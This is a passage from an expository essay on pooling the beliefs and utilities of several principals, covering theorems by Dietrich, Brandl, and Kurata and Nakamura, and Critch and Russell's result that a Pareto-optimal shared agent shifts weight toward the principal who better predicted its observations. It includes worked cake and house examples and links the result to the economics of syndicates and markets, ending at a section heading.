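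Dietrich proves that no other way of pooling beliefs will do, given three requirements.

- *Dynamic rationality*: when everyone learns that the same event has happened, the group's new preferences are its old preferences conditional on that event.
- *Minimal Pareto*: if all the principals hold exactly the same beliefs about everything and are all indifferent between two acts, so is the group.
- *Continuity*: the group's preferences never jump when the principals' preferences change only slightly.

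A rule meets all three if and only if it is *linear-geometric*, meaning that the group's utility is a weighted sum of the principals' utilities and its belief is a geometric pool of their beliefs with nonnegative weights. The theorem assumes that the principals and the group all maximise expected utility and that there are finitely many states and outcomes. The principals' utilities are fixed, while their beliefs can vary freely as long as there is at least one state they all consider possible. In a second version, utilities can vary too, and the weights may then depend on the utilities but not on the beliefs.

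Oddly, the theorem fails if there are exactly two states. In that case, anyone who learns anything learns the whole truth, so even linear pooling never gets into trouble. (The advisers' case has four states, because the hypothesis can be true or false and the result can appear or not.)

Minimal Pareto asks very little. In Dietrich's version of the duel, linear and geometric pooling both override the two men's shared wish to fight. Geometric pooling can also override agreements that look perfectly sound. Suppose Ruth and Tom both think the station has a 50% chance, but they disagree about where it would go:

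| | North side | South side | No station |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 40% | 10% | 50% |
| Tom | 10% | 40% | 50% |
| Linear pool | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| Geometric pool | 22% | 22% | 56% |

The geometric pool gives the station a 44% chance of opening, although both siblings put it at 50%. Suppose they can choose between two bets. The first pays a prize plus a small bonus if the station opens, and the second pays the same prize without the bonus if it doesn't. Both siblings choose the first bet, but the aggregator chooses the second. Dietrich could answer that the siblings' agreement on 50% hides a disagreement about the site. But in this story, nobody's belief that the station will open is based on where it would stand.

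If nobody had brought up the site, the geometric pool would have stayed at 50%. Linear pooling gives 50% under both descriptions, which is the main argument in its favour. Dietrich replies that people who become aware of new possibilities also revise their old probabilities, so linear pooling isn't stable in practice either. That may be true, but his reply doesn't apply if the siblings had both sites in mind all along.

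Geometric pooling also gives each principal with a positive weight a veto, since a single probability of zero makes the whole product zero. This is a serious defect when the zero comes from stubbornness, but it is what the aggregator needs when the zero comes from evidence. When both people at the urn have drawn white balls, each rules out every combination in which their own ball is black, so a geometric pool over the four combinations correctly puts all its probability on two white balls. Pivato and Tchouante point out that averaging hides this kind of private information.

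Yang (2024), in *(Non-)Commutative Aggregation*, argues that pooling opinions and updating them on evidence should not always give the same result in either order. For example, Alice thinks there is a 90% chance of no disease outbreak and a 10% chance of a mild one, while Bob is certain of a severe one. When both learn that there is an outbreak, Alice becomes certain that it is mild, and Bob remains certain that it is severe. Someone who hears only their new opinions, and thinks them equally credible, would give each possibility 50%. Someone who had averaged their earlier opinions and then learned of the outbreak would give a mild one only 9%, because Alice had made a poor forecast.

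Yang proposes that the order should not matter when the experts agreed beforehand on the probability of every state that the evidence rules out, because the evidence then doesn't show who is the better forecaster. Together with some standard conditions, including respect for the experts' unanimous advice, this requires linear pooling. Requiring that the order never matter leads, under similar conditions, to a dictator. Geometric pooling avoids that result only because it can go against unanimous advice, as it did with the north and south sites.

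Dietrich's theorem doesn't cover Alice and Bob, because there is no state that both consider possible. A little doubt on each side would bring them under the theorem without improving Alice's forecast. Whether Yang's objection succeeds depends on what the weights are for. If they measure credibility, a bad forecast is a reason to lower the forecaster's weight. If Ruth and Tom have equal weights because each owns half the house, it is much less clear why a bad forecast should reduce either one's influence.

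### A belief from outside

In the ex post approach, the aggregator takes only utilities from the principals and uses its own belief. Pivato and Tchouante state the corresponding Pareto condition for acts that yield the same outcome in every state, so probabilities don't affect how anyone ranks them. If everyone finds one such act at least as good as another, the aggregator must as well, and if someone also strictly prefers it, the aggregator must strictly prefer it.

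Mongin objects that this approach doesn't specify where the aggregator's belief comes from. In the siblings' case, an aggregator with equal weights keeps the house if it gives the station more than a 55% chance and otherwise sells, so the decision depends entirely on a probability that the approach doesn't supply.

An aggregator that uses its own probability can also override people who agree on both the facts and the choice. Suppose Ruth accepts Tom's estimate of 30%. Keeping the house is then worth 3 to each of them, while selling is worth 4 to one and 7 to the other, so both want to sell. An aggregator that puts the chance of the station at 90% values keeping at 18 in total and selling at 11, so it keeps the house. Either pooling rule would have adopted the siblings' 30% and sold.

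Pivato and Tchouante regard the gap as a proper division of labour. They see no reason why one theorem should answer both the ethical question of what the group should value and the epistemic question of what it should believe. This is persuasive when the aggregator has evidence that the principals lack. A trustee that has read the city's building plans should use them, but one that has read only the same newspapers as Ruth and Tom would need some other reason to prefer its own figure to theirs.

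### Utilities from the last decimal place

A theorem that derives a weighted sum of utilities needs some acts whose odds people agree on. The 2004 theorem uses events to which everyone happens to give the same probability. An aggregator can recognise these events only if it knows everyone's beliefs exactly, and the events change with every piece of news. Pivato and Tchouante instead use events whose odds hardly depend on anyone's beliefs.

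Suppose Ruth expects about 600 millimetres of rain next year and Tom expects about 900. They disagree about the first digit of the total, but if their beliefs are spread smoothly over the possible amounts, both give each possible digit in the fifth decimal place a probability very close to 10%. The probabilities get even closer to 10% at later decimal places. Henri Poincaré used the same idea to explain why people who know nothing about the mechanics of a roulette wheel can agree on its odds. Mark Machina later called it *almost-objective uncertainty*.

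The Pareto condition compares sequences of acts, in which the $n$th act pays out according to the $n$th digit. A person *asymptotically prefers* one sequence to another if, from some point on, each act in the first is better than its counterpart in the second by at least some fixed margin. If all the principals asymptotically prefer one sequence, the aggregator must not asymptotically prefer the other. In the limit, everyone's expected utility depends only on the shared odds, so differences in belief no longer matter and Harsanyi's reasoning applies. If there are two lotteries that everyone ranks the same way, the condition holds if and only if the aggregator's utility is a weighted sum of the principals' utilities, with no negative weights.

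This doesn't constrain the aggregator's belief, so it could still assign the station a 90% probability and keep a house that both siblings want to sell. The version of the paper published in 2024 adds a separate condition for beliefs. When acts have only two possible outcomes and everyone agrees which outcome is better, the aggregator must follow unanimous preferences between those acts. If each principal has a single belief, the aggregator's belief must then be a weighted average of theirs. That rules out 90%, but it also brings back the averages that failed in the urn example.

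### Where the weights come from

None of these theorems determines how much each principal counts. In the 2004 theorem, the weights can depend on everyone's preferences in any way. Brandl removes this freedom for groups of at least three people, using axioms that connect the group's preferences in one situation with its preferences in others. The only rule that satisfies these axioms gives everyone's beliefs the same weight, rescales each person's utilities so that the worst outcome is 0 and the best is 1, and adds up the rescaled utilities.

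Two of the six axioms matter most. The first applies when the group is indifferent between two acts and a member who had been indifferent between all acts comes to prefer one of the two. It requires the group to adopt that preference if the member's new belief gives the acts the same odds as the group's belief did. The second, a weakened form of Arrow's independence condition, lets the group's ranking of two acts depend on how strongly people prefer one to the other. The remaining four require the group to be indifferent if all its members are, to let nobody impose a belief on it, to respond continuously, and to treat everyone alike.

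Brandl uses an example much like the duel to explain why the first axiom applies only where the odds agree. One person gives state 1 a probability of 90%, and another gives it 10%. Each person's favourite outcome is worth 1 to them and nothing to the other. Act $f$ yields the first person's favourite in state 1 and the second person's in state 2, so each expects 0.9 from it. Act $g$ yields a compromise worth 0.9 to the first person, who is therefore indifferent, and 0.8 to the second, who prefers $f$. If we lower the compromise's value to the first person to 0.85, both strictly prefer $f$. The rule overrides this shared preference, because it values $f$ at 1 and $g$ at 1.65.

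Rescaling also makes the decision depend on which outcomes are listed. Ruth's and Tom's utilities both run from 0 to 10, so the siblings start with equal weights. Adding a possible lawsuit, worth −10 to Tom and 0 to Ruth, doubles Tom's range, so everything else he cares about counts half as much. The rule then keeps the house if the probability of a station is above 50%, rather than 55%, even if neither sibling thinks a lawsuit could happen. The rule also leaves out the beliefs of anyone who is indifferent between all acts, because that person's preferences reveal nothing about their beliefs. A surveyor who knew all about the station but didn't care what became of the house would have no say.

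### Keeping more than one belief

An aggregator can also keep a set of beliefs instead of settling on one probability, as in Bewley's model. Danan and co-authors proved in 2016 that, assuming the full Pareto principle, this set can contain only beliefs that every principal who counts finds plausible.

A second theorem in the same paper weakens the principle to *common-taste Pareto*, which requires the aggregator to follow a unanimous preference only if everyone ranks all the outcomes involved in the same way. The aggregator's utility is then a weighted sum of the principals' utilities, and each belief in the aggregator's set must be a weighted average of beliefs that the principals find plausible. *Utilitarian Preferences With Multiple Priors* (2016) also limits the set to weighted averages, so the group is no more uncertain than its members' disagreement requires.

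If Ruth takes seriously any probability from 40% to 70% and Tom any from 20% to 50%, common-taste Pareto allows the aggregator any set within 20% to 70%. The aggregator could settle on 70% alone, ignoring the range from 40% to 50% that both siblings find plausible. Kurata and Nakamura (2025), in *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, add a condition that prevents this. If the principals' tastes agree and none of them judges $f$ at least as good as $g$, the aggregator must not judge it so either. They prove that the aggregator's set must then contain, for any choice of one belief from each principal's set, some weighted average of the chosen beliefs. For the siblings, it must include everything from 40% to 50%, because the same probability in that range can be chosen from both sets.

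In one of their examples, two politicians, Ann and Bob, are considering a reform. It would be worth 30 to each of them in one state and −70 in the other, so it is worthwhile only if the good state is at least 70% likely. Ann's probabilities for that state run from 60% to 80% and Bob's from 20% to 30%, so Ann is undecided and Bob is opposed. Under common-taste Pareto, the aggregator could adopt 80% and endorse a reform that neither of them endorses, but the new condition forbids this.

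Without the restriction to common tastes, the condition would be far too strong. Suppose instead that the reform is worth 30 to Ann and −70 to Bob in one state, and the reverse in the other, and that both take seriously any probability from 20% to 80%. Each thinks the reform might be worthwhile, so neither will call the status quo at least as good. Yet the reform lowers their total utility by 40 in either state, so an aggregator that adds their utilities prefers the status quo. Kurata and Nakamura show that an aggregator that respected every such shared hesitation would have to count only one person's utilities, even if everyone had the same set of beliefs, as long as that set contained more than one. A companion paper, *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (Kurata and Nakamura 2026), shows that the unrestricted condition doesn't force this when people agree on the odds but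 are unsure of their own tastes. It then requires only that, for any choice of one utility function from each person's set, the aggregator's set contains some weighted sum of the chosen functions.

An aggregator that retains a set of probabilities can't always reach a decision. If Ruth is at 60% and Tom at 30%, an aggregator that retains the whole range between them can't choose between keeping the house and selling it, because keeping is better at 60% and selling is better at 30%. It needs a further rule, such as choosing the act with the best worst case. Keeping is worth 6 at worst and selling is worth 11, so under this rule it would sell. A more general rule takes a weighted average of each act's worst and best cases, but somebody has to choose how cautious to be. Kurata and Nakamura accept that a ranking completed in this way no longer satisfies their condition itself.

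A wider set of beliefs does not protect the siblings' agreement about the contracts either. If an aggregator weights their utilities equally, the sweetened $b$ is better than $a$ by 0.2 under every probability of a station, so the aggregator prefers $b$ however many beliefs it keeps.

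## How a Pareto-optimal policy shifts weight to the better predictor

Linear pooling, geometric pooling and the ex post approach can each overrule a preference that every principal shares, and principals who are free to walk away may not accept that. Two countries considering a joint AI system, or a couple buying a household robot, will compare a shared system with having one each. They will look for a *policy*, a rule that fixes in advance what the agent does after every possible history of observations. They will keep looking as long as some other policy seems better to all of them, each judging by their own beliefs.

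Three papers from the University of California, Berkeley, show that an agent following a Pareto-optimal policy must pursue each principal's utility using that principal's own beliefs, and must over time give more weight to whoever better predicted what the agent observed. Critch (2017) proved this in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, hoping to make sharing an AI system more attractive than racing to build rival ones. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, restated the theorem for any agent that follows a policy, including a corporation. Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, shortened the proof and tried the idea out in a small simulation.

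### Who gets the cake

All three papers use the same example. Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. It can give the whole cake to either of them or cut it in half. Each of them values no cake at 0, half a cake at 20 and a whole cake at 30. Neither cares what colour the cake is, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red, and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. (In two of the papers they disagree about how the cake will look to the robot's sensors, which makes no difference to the sums.)

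If the robot always cuts the cake in half, Alice and Bob each get 20. If it instead gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each of them expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this policy to sharing.

An agent that adds up utilities with fixed weights will never find this colour-dependent policy. Let Alice's weight be $r$ and Bob's $1 - r$, and let the robot choose after it has seen the cake. Giving Alice the whole cake is worth $30r$, giving Bob the whole cake is worth $30(1-r)$, and splitting it is worth $20r + 20(1-r) = 20$. None of these values depends on the cake's colour, so whatever the colour, the robot gives the whole cake to Bob if $r$ is below one third, gives it to Alice if $r$ is above two thirds, and splits it in between.

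The remaining cases are ties. When Alice's weight is exactly two thirds, giving her everything and splitting the cake are equally good, so the robot could choose between them based on the colour. But Bob would still never get more than half the cake, so he would expect 20 at most. Likewise, when Alice's weight is one third, she would expect 20 at most. Whatever the fixed weight, at least one of them expects 20 or less, when both could have expected 27.

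### A separate model for each principal

The cake example involves one observation and one action. To cover longer tasks, the papers use a *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP, a standard model of an agent that acts in a world it can't fully see. At each step the world is in some state, and the agent receives an observation that depends on the state but may not reveal it. The agent then acts, and the state and the action together determine the probabilities of the next state. For a household robot, the state might be where everything in the house is, and the observation might be a camera image. The process ends after a fixed number of steps.

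Each principal has their own POMDP. Alice's contains her probabilities for how the world starts and how it changes, her probabilities for what the robot will observe in each state, and her utility function $U_1$. Bob's contains his own versions of these. The two models must have the same actions, possible observations and number of steps, because one policy has to run in both. Nothing else has to match, so Alice's model could include states that Bob's does not have. Utility depends on the whole sequence of states and need not be a sum of per-step rewards.

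The theorem rests on two assumptions about the principals and their agent.

- *Common knowledge*: the principals know the policy and each other's beliefs, they know that they know them, and so on, and they still disagree. People who negotiate usually learn something from each other's opinions, and the theorem applies only once that has stopped.
- *Policy mixing*: before it starts, the agent can pick between two policies at random and then stick to the one it picked. A principal's expected utility from the mixture is then the weighted average of what that principal expects from each policy.

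### The proof

Take a sheet of graph paper and mark a point for every policy. The horizontal position is Alice's expected utility according to her beliefs, and the vertical position is Bob's according to his. Because the agent can mix any two policies, every point on the line between two marked points is marked as well, so the points form a convex region, without dents or holes. The Pareto-optimal policies lie on its upper right edge. At any point on that edge one can lay a ruler so that the whole region is on one side of it, and the slope of the ruler gives two weights. So for every Pareto-optimal policy there are weights $w_1, w_2 \geq 0$, adding up to one, for which the policy maximises

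$$w_1\,E_1[U_1] + w_2\,E_2[U_2].$$

Here $E_1$ is an expectation under Alice's beliefs and $E_2$ one under Bob's.

The next step is to replace the two problems with one imaginary problem. First, a hidden coin lands on "Alice" with probability $w_1$ or on "Bob" with probability $w_2$. The world then works as the named person believes, and the agent's payoff is that person's utility. The agent never sees the coin, so its expected payoff from a policy is $w_1$ times what Alice expects plus $w_2$ times what Bob expects, which is the sum above. A policy that maximises the sum is therefore an optimal policy for a single agent facing this imaginary problem.

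How to solve such a problem is well known. After each history, the agent picks the action with the highest expected payoff given what it has seen, on the assumption that it will go on choosing in the same way. In the imaginary problem, the agent has to average over the two ways the coin may have landed, and what it has observed is evidence about the coin. Write $h_i$ for the history at step $i$, which consists of the observations $o_{\leq i}$ so far and the actions $a_{<i}$ before now. By Bayes' rule,

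$$P(\text{coin} = j \mid h_i) \;\propto\; w_j\,P_j\big(o_{\leq i} \mid do(a_{<i})\big).$$

The symbol *do* marks the probability of the observations when someone sets those actions from outside. The agent learns nothing about the coin from the actions, since it chose them without seeing how the coin landed.

Putting these probabilities into the expected payoff gives the theorem. After history $h_i$, the agent must choose an action, or a random mixture of actions, $\alpha$ that maximises

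$$w_1\,P_1\big(o_{\leq i} \mid do(a_{<i})\big)\,E_1[U_1 \mid h_i, \alpha] \;+\; w_2\,P_2\big(o_{\leq i} \mid do(a_{<i})\big)\,E_2[U_2 \mid h_i, \alpha].$$

Each expectation depends on what the agent will do later, so one solves for the last step and works backwards. The proof is the same with more principals, except that the sum has more terms.

The initial weight $w_j$ is fixed when the principals adopt the policy. From then on, the agent multiplies $w_j$ by the probability that principal $j$ gave to what the agent has observed. The product is principal $j$'s *priority weight*.

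If Alice and Bob have the same beliefs, they give every observation the same probability. That probability is a common factor and can be dropped, so the agent maximises the expected value of $w_1U_1 + w_2U_2$ with fixed weights. This is Harsanyi's rule, which Critch and Russell derive as a corollary.

### When a weight is zero

All three papers state the theorem that a policy is Pareto-optimal if and only if it satisfies the recursion for some pair of weights, one of which may be zero. Whether the theorem holds when a weight is zero depends on the definition of Pareto optimality, and the papers don't all use the same one.

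Both Critch and Desai et al. call a policy Pareto-optimal if no other policy is strictly better for both principals. If Alice has all the weight, a policy that satisfies the recursion gives her the highest expected utility she can get. No other policy is strictly better for her, so none is strictly better for both principals, and the theorem holds in this case.

Critch and Russell use a stricter definition, under which any policy that is better for one principal must be worse for another. Suppose Alice starts with all the weight and is certain that the cake will be red. If it turns out green, both priority weights are zero, because Bob started with none and Alice thought this couldn't happen. The recursion then allows the robot to do anything, so a policy that gives Alice the cake whatever its color satisfies it. But a policy that gives Bob the cake if it is green would raise his expected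 utility from 0 to 27 without lowering Alice's, since she is certain it will be red. The first policy is therefore not Pareto-optimal in this sense.

Requiring both weights to be positive fixes the problem. This excludes no policy that is Pareto-optimal in the stricter sense, because with finitely many actions, observations and steps, every such policy maximises the weighted sum for some pair of positive weights.

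All three versions also have a smaller gap. The recursion constrains what the agent would do even after actions it never takes, though a foolish plan there would harm no one. The "only if" half therefore holds only for histories the policy can reach.

### Dividing the cake by the recursion

Alice and Bob start with equal weights. When the robot sees a red cake, it multiplies Alice's weight by 0.9 and Bob's by 0.1. Rescaled to add up to one, the weights are 0.9 and 0.1. Giving Alice the whole cake is now worth 0.9 × 30 = 27, splitting it is worth 20, and giving it to Bob is worth 3. If the cake is green, Alice's and Bob's figures are swapped. The recursion therefore reproduces the policy of giving the whole cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green, which no fixed weights could do.

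Other initial weights lead to other Pareto-optimal policies:

| Alice's initial weight divided by Bob's | Red cake | Green cake | Alice expects | Bob expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/18 | Bob | Bob | 0 | 30 |
| 1/18 to 2/9 | Split | Bob | 18 | 29 |
| 2/9 to 4.5 | Alice | Bob | 27 | 27 |
| 4.5 to 18 | Alice | Split | 29 | 18 |
| Above 18 | Alice | Alice | 30 | 0 |

The table omits the policy of always splitting the cake because the middle row is better for both principals. It includes the policy of always giving Alice the whole cake because any change would lower her expected utility. Every row is Pareto-optimal, so Pareto optimality gives no basis for choosing among them, and Critch says two nations would be unlikely to agree to a policy that serves only one of them.

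A milder disagreement might not change what the robot does. Suppose Alice gives red a probability of $c$ and Bob gives green the same probability, again with equal weights. After a red cake, Alice's share of the weight is $c$. Giving her the whole cake is worth $30c$, against 20 for splitting it, so the robot splits the cake unless $c$ is above two thirds. Half a cake is worth two thirds as much as a whole one, so a person less confident than that would rather have a certain half than gamble it for the whole. At 60%, the robot shifts its weights after seeing the cake but still splits it.

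Small shifts add up, though. Suppose the robot divides a new cake every day and the utilities of the cakes add up. Alice thinks each cake has a 60% chance of being red, whatever came before, and Bob thinks it has a 40% chance. Each red cake multiplies the ratio of Alice's weight to Bob's by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5:

| Red cakes in a row | Ratio of weights | Alice's share | Latest cake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 to 1 | 60% | Split |
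| 2 | 2.25 to 1 | 69% | Alice |
| 6 | 11.4 to 1 | 92% | Alice |

A green cake divides the ratio by 1.5, so only the lead of one colour over the other matters. The robot splits the cake while neither colour is more than one ahead, and otherwise gives it all to the person whose colour is leading. Alice assigns probability 0.36 to two reds and 0.48 to one of each, so she values the second day's cake at 0.36 × 30 + 0.48 × 20 = 20.4, slightly more than the 20 she would get from sharing. Bob gets the same figure.

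### Why both expect to gain weight

Before the single cake arrives, Alice thinks there is a 90% chance that her share of the weight will rise from 0.5 to 0.9 and a 10% chance that it will fall to 0.1, so her expected share is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Bob's expected share for himself is also 0.82. The two shares will add up to 1 whatever the colour, so Alice and Bob cannot both be right.

This happens whenever principals disagree about what the agent will observe. Let $P(o) = w_1P_1(o) + w_2P_2(o)$, and let $s(o) = w_1P_1(o)/P(o)$ be Alice's share after observation $o$. Then $P_1(o) = s(o)P(o)/w_1$, and the share Alice expects to have is

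$$\sum_o P_1(o)\,s(o) \;=\; \frac{1}{w_1}\sum_o P(o)\,s(o)^2 \;\geq\; \frac{1}{w_1}\Big(\sum_o P(o)\,s(o)\Big)^2 = \frac{w_1^2}{w_1} = w_1.$$

The inequality holds because the average of a set of squares is never less than the square of the average. The two are equal only if Alice's share is the same after every possible observation, which means that she and Bob give each observation the same probability. Otherwise, each of them expects to have more weight afterward than at the start.

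Alice wants the bet because she expects red, and Bob wants it because he expects green, so their agreement on the policy is spurious unanimity in Mongin's sense. The policy also fails the no-betting test. Under any shared belief, the chances of red and green add up to 100%, so the bet gives them an expected total of 30, while sharing the cake gives them 40. The theorem assumes ex ante Pareto, so it doesn't justify the policy to someone who rejects that principle in cases like this.

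### More than trusting the better forecaster

An aggregator that averages beliefs already gives more weight to people who have been right. Suppose one starts with the average of Alice's and Bob's beliefs about the daily cakes and updates by Bayes' rule. After six reds in a row, it gives Alice's forecasts about 11 times as much weight as Bob's, the same ratio as before. But it uses this ratio only to predict the next cake. If it counts the two utilities equally, it still cuts every cake in half.

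The Pareto-optimal robot uses the ratio to decide whose wishes get more weight. Critch admits that this is a little counterintuitive, but it follows from Pareto optimality, because principals who refused to let the weights shift would pass up deals they both wanted.

In another way, the robot relies *less* on the better forecaster than the averaging aggregator does. Suppose that after those six red cakes it has to decide whether to serve Bob's lunch in the garden tomorrow. Lunch outdoors is worth 10 to Bob if the day is dry and −10 if it rains, lunch indoors is worth 0, and Alice doesn't care. Bob puts the chance of a dry day at 80%, and Alice puts it at 20%. The averaging aggregator puts it at about 25%, close to Alice's estimate, and serves lunch indoors. The Pareto-optimal robot uses Bob's own forecast to value lunch outdoors for him, which gives 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6. Bob's weight is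 small but positive, so the weighted value is above 0 and the robot serves lunch outdoors.

So Bob's poor record reduces his influence wherever his interests compete with Alice's, but does not correct his mistakes about what will be good for him. If Alice's forecasts are as good as her record suggests, Bob will probably eat his lunch in the rain even though the robot had a better forecast available.

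### How the policy avoids Mongin's theorem

Mongin's theorem rules out any aggregator that has one belief and one utility function, respects unanimous preferences and copies neither principal. The Pareto-optimal agent respects unanimous preferences. When both weights are positive, it also copies neither principal, so it can't have both one belief and one utility function.

The siblings' contracts show which. Suppose an agent will hear the city's announcement and then take either rent or cash for the house. With the siblings' utilities as before and equal initial weights (of 1 each, to keep the numbers simple), the recursion gives these totals, with Ruth's term first:

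| | Rent | Cash |
|---|---|---|
| Station | 0.6 × 6 + 0.3 × 5 = 5.1 | 0.6 × 4 + 0.3 × 7 = 4.5 |
| No station | 0.4 × 6 + 0.7 × 5 = 5.9 | 0.4 × 4 + 0.7 × 7 = 6.5 |

The agent takes rent if the station is coming and cash if it isn't. This is contract $a$, which both siblings want. The agent would still choose $a$ if contract $b$ came with the small bonus that led an aggregator with a single belief to overrule the siblings. But the agent's preference between rent and cash depends on whether the station is coming, although neither sibling's does. So its utility depends on the state, which the theorem doesn't allow.

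The agent adds up the siblings' expected utilities, as calculated on the day they adopt the policy. This is the rule from Mongin's 1998 paper. The Berkeley papers add an explanation of how an agent following it behaves as it learns.

The agent can be solving an ordinary problem, with one belief and one utility function, even though the theorem seems to forbid it, because the imaginary problem has extra states. Each of these states includes how the coin landed as well as whether the station opens, and the coin determines whose utility counts. If we consider only the states that exist, the agent's utility function changes from one state to another.

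The drawback, as Mongin found, is that the agent's choices no longer reveal a definite belief. Suppose we measure Bob's utilities in units a tenth of the size, so that every figure is ten times as large, and divide his initial weight by ten. The agent will act exactly as before, but the probability that the coin landed on "Bob" will have changed. A weight of 0.5 can therefore be read as a belief only after someone has fixed the scales. The factor by which an observation changes the ratio of the weights depends only on the principals' probabilities, so the choice of scales does not affect it.

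### Settling bets and discovering values

All three papers describe the agent as settling bets. Critch and Russell give the example of two people who bet $100 on whether Michael Jackson was born in 1958 or 1959. The year doesn't affect any decision either of them has to make, but it determines whom the person holding the money should pay.

The owners of a shared agent can bet with its future effort, which is more general than money. In Critch's example, Alice is 90% sure that the Four Horsemen will appear tomorrow, and Bob is 80% sure that they won't. Alice can offer Bob a deal in which the agent favours her values if the Horsemen appear and his if they don't, and both are happy with this exchange. If the agent could still settle another bet that both wanted, its policy would not be Pareto-optimal. On this reading, the recursion describes an agent that settles a bet at every step, with stakes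 that leave no further bet both would want.

The weights shift exactly as they would in a bet, but the consequences can differ. In a bet on trivia, the loser pays a sum fixed in advance. Here, the same shift in weight may lose Bob a cake or nothing at all, depending on what the agent later has to decide. In the example where Alice and Bob were each 60% confident about a single cake, the weights shifted but neither of them lost anything.

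Critch also offers a stranger interpretation, in terms of *moral realism*, the view that moral questions have objectively right answers. Suppose the hidden coin is a real fact that the agent is trying to discover. Either the world works as Alice thinks and her utility function is the correct one, or the world works as Bob thinks and his is. Evidence about how the world works is then also evidence about what is worth pursuing. Critch grants that the coin is a fiction and that philosophers often regard mixing "is" and "ought" in this way as a plain error. But many people feel that observing the world can answer moral questions. He suggests that a person unconsciously acting on a mixture of several outlooks might experience a shift in the weights as finding such an answer.

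He presents no evidence that anyone's mind works this way, and the cake example does little to support the idea. A robot that saw a red cake would conclude that Alice's appetite mattered more than Bob's, but the colour of a cake is no evidence of that. The idea is more plausible for outlooks that combine factual beliefs with values. Someone torn between two political traditions, each with its own economic forecasts and ideals, may well drift towards the ideals of whichever tradition forecast the last recession. People could have this tendency without it being a good way to choose ideals.

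### What economists already knew

Economists already knew much of this from studying people who divide money rather than direct a robot. Wilson (1968), in *The theory of syndicates*, considered a group that makes a joint decision under uncertainty and shares the proceeds. Its members may differ both in their attitudes to risk and in the probabilities they assign to events. Wilson asked when such a group behaves like one person with a group utility and a group probability. Wilson (1967), in *A Pareto-Optimal Dividend Policy*, had already worked out a special case in which the group decides repeatedly.

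Amershi and Stoeckenius (1981), in *Wilson's Theory of Syndicates Revisited*, explain the condition behind these results, which goes back to the economist Karl Borch. In each state, a Pareto-optimal division makes the product of three numbers the same for every member: the member's initial weight, the probability the member gave to that state, and the value to the member of one more dollar. If the products differed, moving a dollar in that state from one member to another would increase the weighted sum.

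Suppose Alice and Bob share $100 instead of a cake, and each has logarithmic utility, so the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to how many they already have. With equal initial weights, Borch's condition gives Alice $90 if red comes up and $10 if green does. In each case, each person's share of the money equals their priority weight. In deciding which ventures to take on, such a group also behaves as if it had a single belief, the average of its members' beliefs.

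This doesn't contradict Mongin's theorem, because the group ranks only total payoffs. The ranking leaves open how to divide each total, and the members settle their bets through that division. Mongin's aggregator has to rank acts that already specify what everyone gets.

For some groups, no single group belief fits the members' joint choices. Amershi and Stoeckenius give an example in which one member has logarithmic utility and the other's utility is the square root of the money. A group with differing beliefs acts like one person if each member's share, in any given state, is a linear function of the total. Wilson had claimed that this condition is also necessary. *The Theory of Syndicates and Linear Sharing Rules* (Amershi and Stoeckenius, 1983) corrected this, since some groups act like one person without linear shares. Linear shares are necessary for groups that would act like one person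 under any set of beliefs.

The shift of weight over time also has a precedent in the old idea that markets reward accurate traders until prices reflect those traders' beliefs. Blume and Easley (2006) proved in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* that in any Pareto-optimal allocation, who survives in the long run depends only on people's beliefs and on how heavily they discount the future. They give a simple version in *The Market Organism* (2006), in which a planner maximises a weighted sum of the traders' expected utilities, each calculated from the trader's own beliefs. In the planner's solution, each trader's initial weight is multiplied by the probability the trader gave to everything that has happened so far, which is the factor in Critch's recursion.

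If the traders have logarithmic utility and discount the future equally, their shares of total wealth change by Bayes' rule, just as a single observer would update the probability that each trader's model is right. QuantEcon's *Heterogeneous Beliefs and Financial Markets*, an online lecture, shows that a trader's weight in the planner's sum then equals the probability this observer would give to that trader's model. If two traders have different beliefs that are equally far from the truth, their shares swing back and forth and never settle, as Alice's and Bob's would if half the daily cakes were red.

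Accuracy isn't all that counts in these models. In the version where events are independent from one period to the next, Blume and Easley give each trader a survival index,

$$\log \beta_i - \sum_s \rho(s)\,\log\frac{\rho(s)}{\rho_i(s)},$$

where $\beta_i$ is the factor by which the trader discounts each further period, $\rho$ is the true probability of each state and $\rho_i$ is the trader's own. The sum measures how far the trader's beliefs are from the truth. Anyone whose index is below the highest ends up with a share that shrinks to nothing. Suppose an event is really 50% likely. A trader who thinks it is 60% likely loses about 0.020 from the index, while moving from a discount factor of 0.95 to 0.97 adds about 0.021. So the mistaken but more patient trader would, very slowly, take everything from an accurate one.

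These results assume complete markets, in which people can trade on every possible event. Blume and Easley show that in incomplete markets, where some of these bets are unavailable, the better forecaster may not win. *A Case for Incomplete Markets* (2015), which they wrote with three co-authors, proposes a new welfare criterion for comparing market structures when beliefs differ, rather than relying on Pareto optimality alone.

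Economists had also found a recursive way to continue a Pareto-optimal plan. In *The Dynamics of Efficient Asset Trading with Heterogeneous Beliefs*, Beker and Espino (2007) show that a planner needs only the current state, everyone's current beliefs and the ratio of the probabilities they gave to past events, rather than the whole history. They also show that when people learn, the ratio converges if everyone knows how the data arise and had not ruled out the truth.

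The weights shift much less when the principals learn from the evidence than when they stick to conflicting models. In the daily cake example, suppose Alice and Bob both know that the long-run share of red cakes is either 60% or 40%. Alice starts out 60% confident that the share is 60%, and Bob starts out 40% confident. After six reds in a row, both think 60% is much more likely than before, and the ratio of their weights is only about 1.4 to 1, compared with 11 to 1 when neither learns. The ratio never passes 1.5 to 1, however many red cakes arrive, and the robot keeps cutting them in half.

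Neither Critch and Russell nor Desai and colleagues cite this economic work, and they describe their theorem as using only basic facts about convexity and linear algebra. Their theorem is more general. In the economists' models, nobody's actions affect which state comes next, there is a good to divide, and utility is a sum over periods. In a POMDP, the agent's actions can change both the world and what the agent observes, and the principals' utility may depend on the whole course of events. There need not be a good to divide, because the principals are dividing control over what the agent does next.

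## What happens when one principal is losing

A principal who loses control over a shared agent still has to live with what the agent does, whereas someone who loses a bet for money can pay and leave. Desai and colleagues ran a small simulation of this and estimated, at each step, how much the losing principal still expected to get.

### Two goals on a frozen lake

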